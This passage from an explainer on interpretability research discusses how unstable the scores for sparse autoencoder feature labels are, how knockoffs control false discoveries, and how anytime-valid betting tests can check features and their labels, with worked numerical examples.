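| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The random draw of examples affected scores more than the choice of explainer did for every measure except fuzzing, although the draw should be irrelevant. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. Some of the variation between collections of text may be real, because a feature can behave differently on computer code than on news. But the scores were also unstable between two collections of general text, the Pile and C4.

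Averages over many features hid most of this variation. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. The labels also stayed similar when their scores changed a lot, so similar labels don't show that a score is stable.

Averaging several draws would help with some measures. If one draw has a reliability of $r$, the average of $n$ independent draws has a reliability of

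$$\frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

Detection on Pythia, with $r$ at 0.18, would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75, which the researchers count as good. Detection on Apertus would need about 40. The estimates for simulation and purity are around zero, so there is no evidence that any number of draws would be enough. These figures come from small tests with ten inactive sentences per label, and larger tests would presumably give more stable results.

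A score can be quite stable and still be wrong, as the 0.95 for "aggression" on the anger feature would be. The researchers say they tested the reliability of the scores, not their validity.

### Testing thousands of features at once

Testing every feature in a dictionary will produce some impressive results by chance. If none of 16,384 features had anything to do with aggression, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 819 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each feature with a fake copy. The method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the selected features.

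Enkhbayar applied it to film reviews that people had marked as positive or negative:

1. Run 4,096 sentences through Pythia-70M and keep the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features.
2. Create a fake copy of each feature, the knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other features, but the program generates them without using the positive and negative marks.
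3. Train one classifier to predict the marks from all 1,024 real and fake features.
4. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight. The result is $W_j$.
5. Select the features with $W_j$ above a threshold.

A feature unrelated to the marks is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

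$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

With $q$ at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and a twelfth feature would raise the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee is only approximate here, because the knockoffs assume that feature activations follow a normal distribution, while most SAE features are zero most of the time. Enkhbayar also goes too far in describing the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, because the method limits false findings but not how many real ones it misses. A feature can also be correctly labelled "plural nouns" without predicting whether a review is positive.

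Knockoffs test whether a feature is associated with the marks, which doesn't establish what the feature means. They can still help distinguish neighbouring concepts, because the classifier considers all features together. Suppose people mark the invented corpus for aggression and the dictionary has a clean feature for each concept. The aggression feature predicts the marks perfectly, so the anger feature adds nothing and would probably not be selected. If the dictionary has an anger feature but no aggression feature, the method would select the anger feature as the best predictor available, and someone might take this as support for labelling it "aggression".

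### Tests that can stop at any time

A related problem arises when a model searching for counterexamples keeps writing texts until it has enough evidence, because ordinary significance tests don't account for stopping based on the results. If a researcher runs a test with a 5% false positive rate after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first positive result, the real false positive rate is about 19%.

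Anytime-valid tests keep their error guarantee no matter when the researcher stops testing. They work like a series of fair bets against a hypothesis. A bettor starts with a stake of 1. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) uses such bets to test whether a feature is necessary to the model, by comparing runs with and without the feature. It also applies a rule that limits the share of false findings across a large dictionary, even when the features depend on each other. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) covers experiments that change a model's activations, including those where the researcher monitors results as they arrive or focuses on suspected failures.

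Both methods test what happens when someone intervenes on the model, so neither tests whether "aggression" is the right word for a feature. Guo and colleagues add that neither knockoffs nor Khera's ablation test establishes how strongly a particular edit, such as steering, will affect the output.

The same mathematics would work for a label if the bets were about meaning. Each bet would use a pair of texts, one with harmless anger and one with calm aggression. If the label "aggression" is right, the feature should respond more strongly to the angry text in at most half of the pairs. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 when the angry text gets the stronger response, and by 0.5 otherwise. If the feature tracks only anger, every bet would win and the stake would reach 25.6 after eight pairs, which is enough to reject the label for a single feature.

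The required stake is higher when checking a whole dictionary. To keep the false discovery rate at 10% among 16,384 features, a check that flags $k$ labels needs a stake of at least $16{,}384 / (0.1\,k)$ for each. If it flags 1,638 labels, the required stake is about 100, which an anger feature would reach after 12 pairs. Bets on the feature halfway between anger and aggression would win only about half the time, so its stake would shrink and its label would pass.

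The guarantee also depends on the texts being unbiased. If a biased generator makes a genuine aggression feature respond more strongly to the angry text in most pairs, the test will reject a correct label, and adding more pairs from the same generator will make the evidence against that label look stronger.
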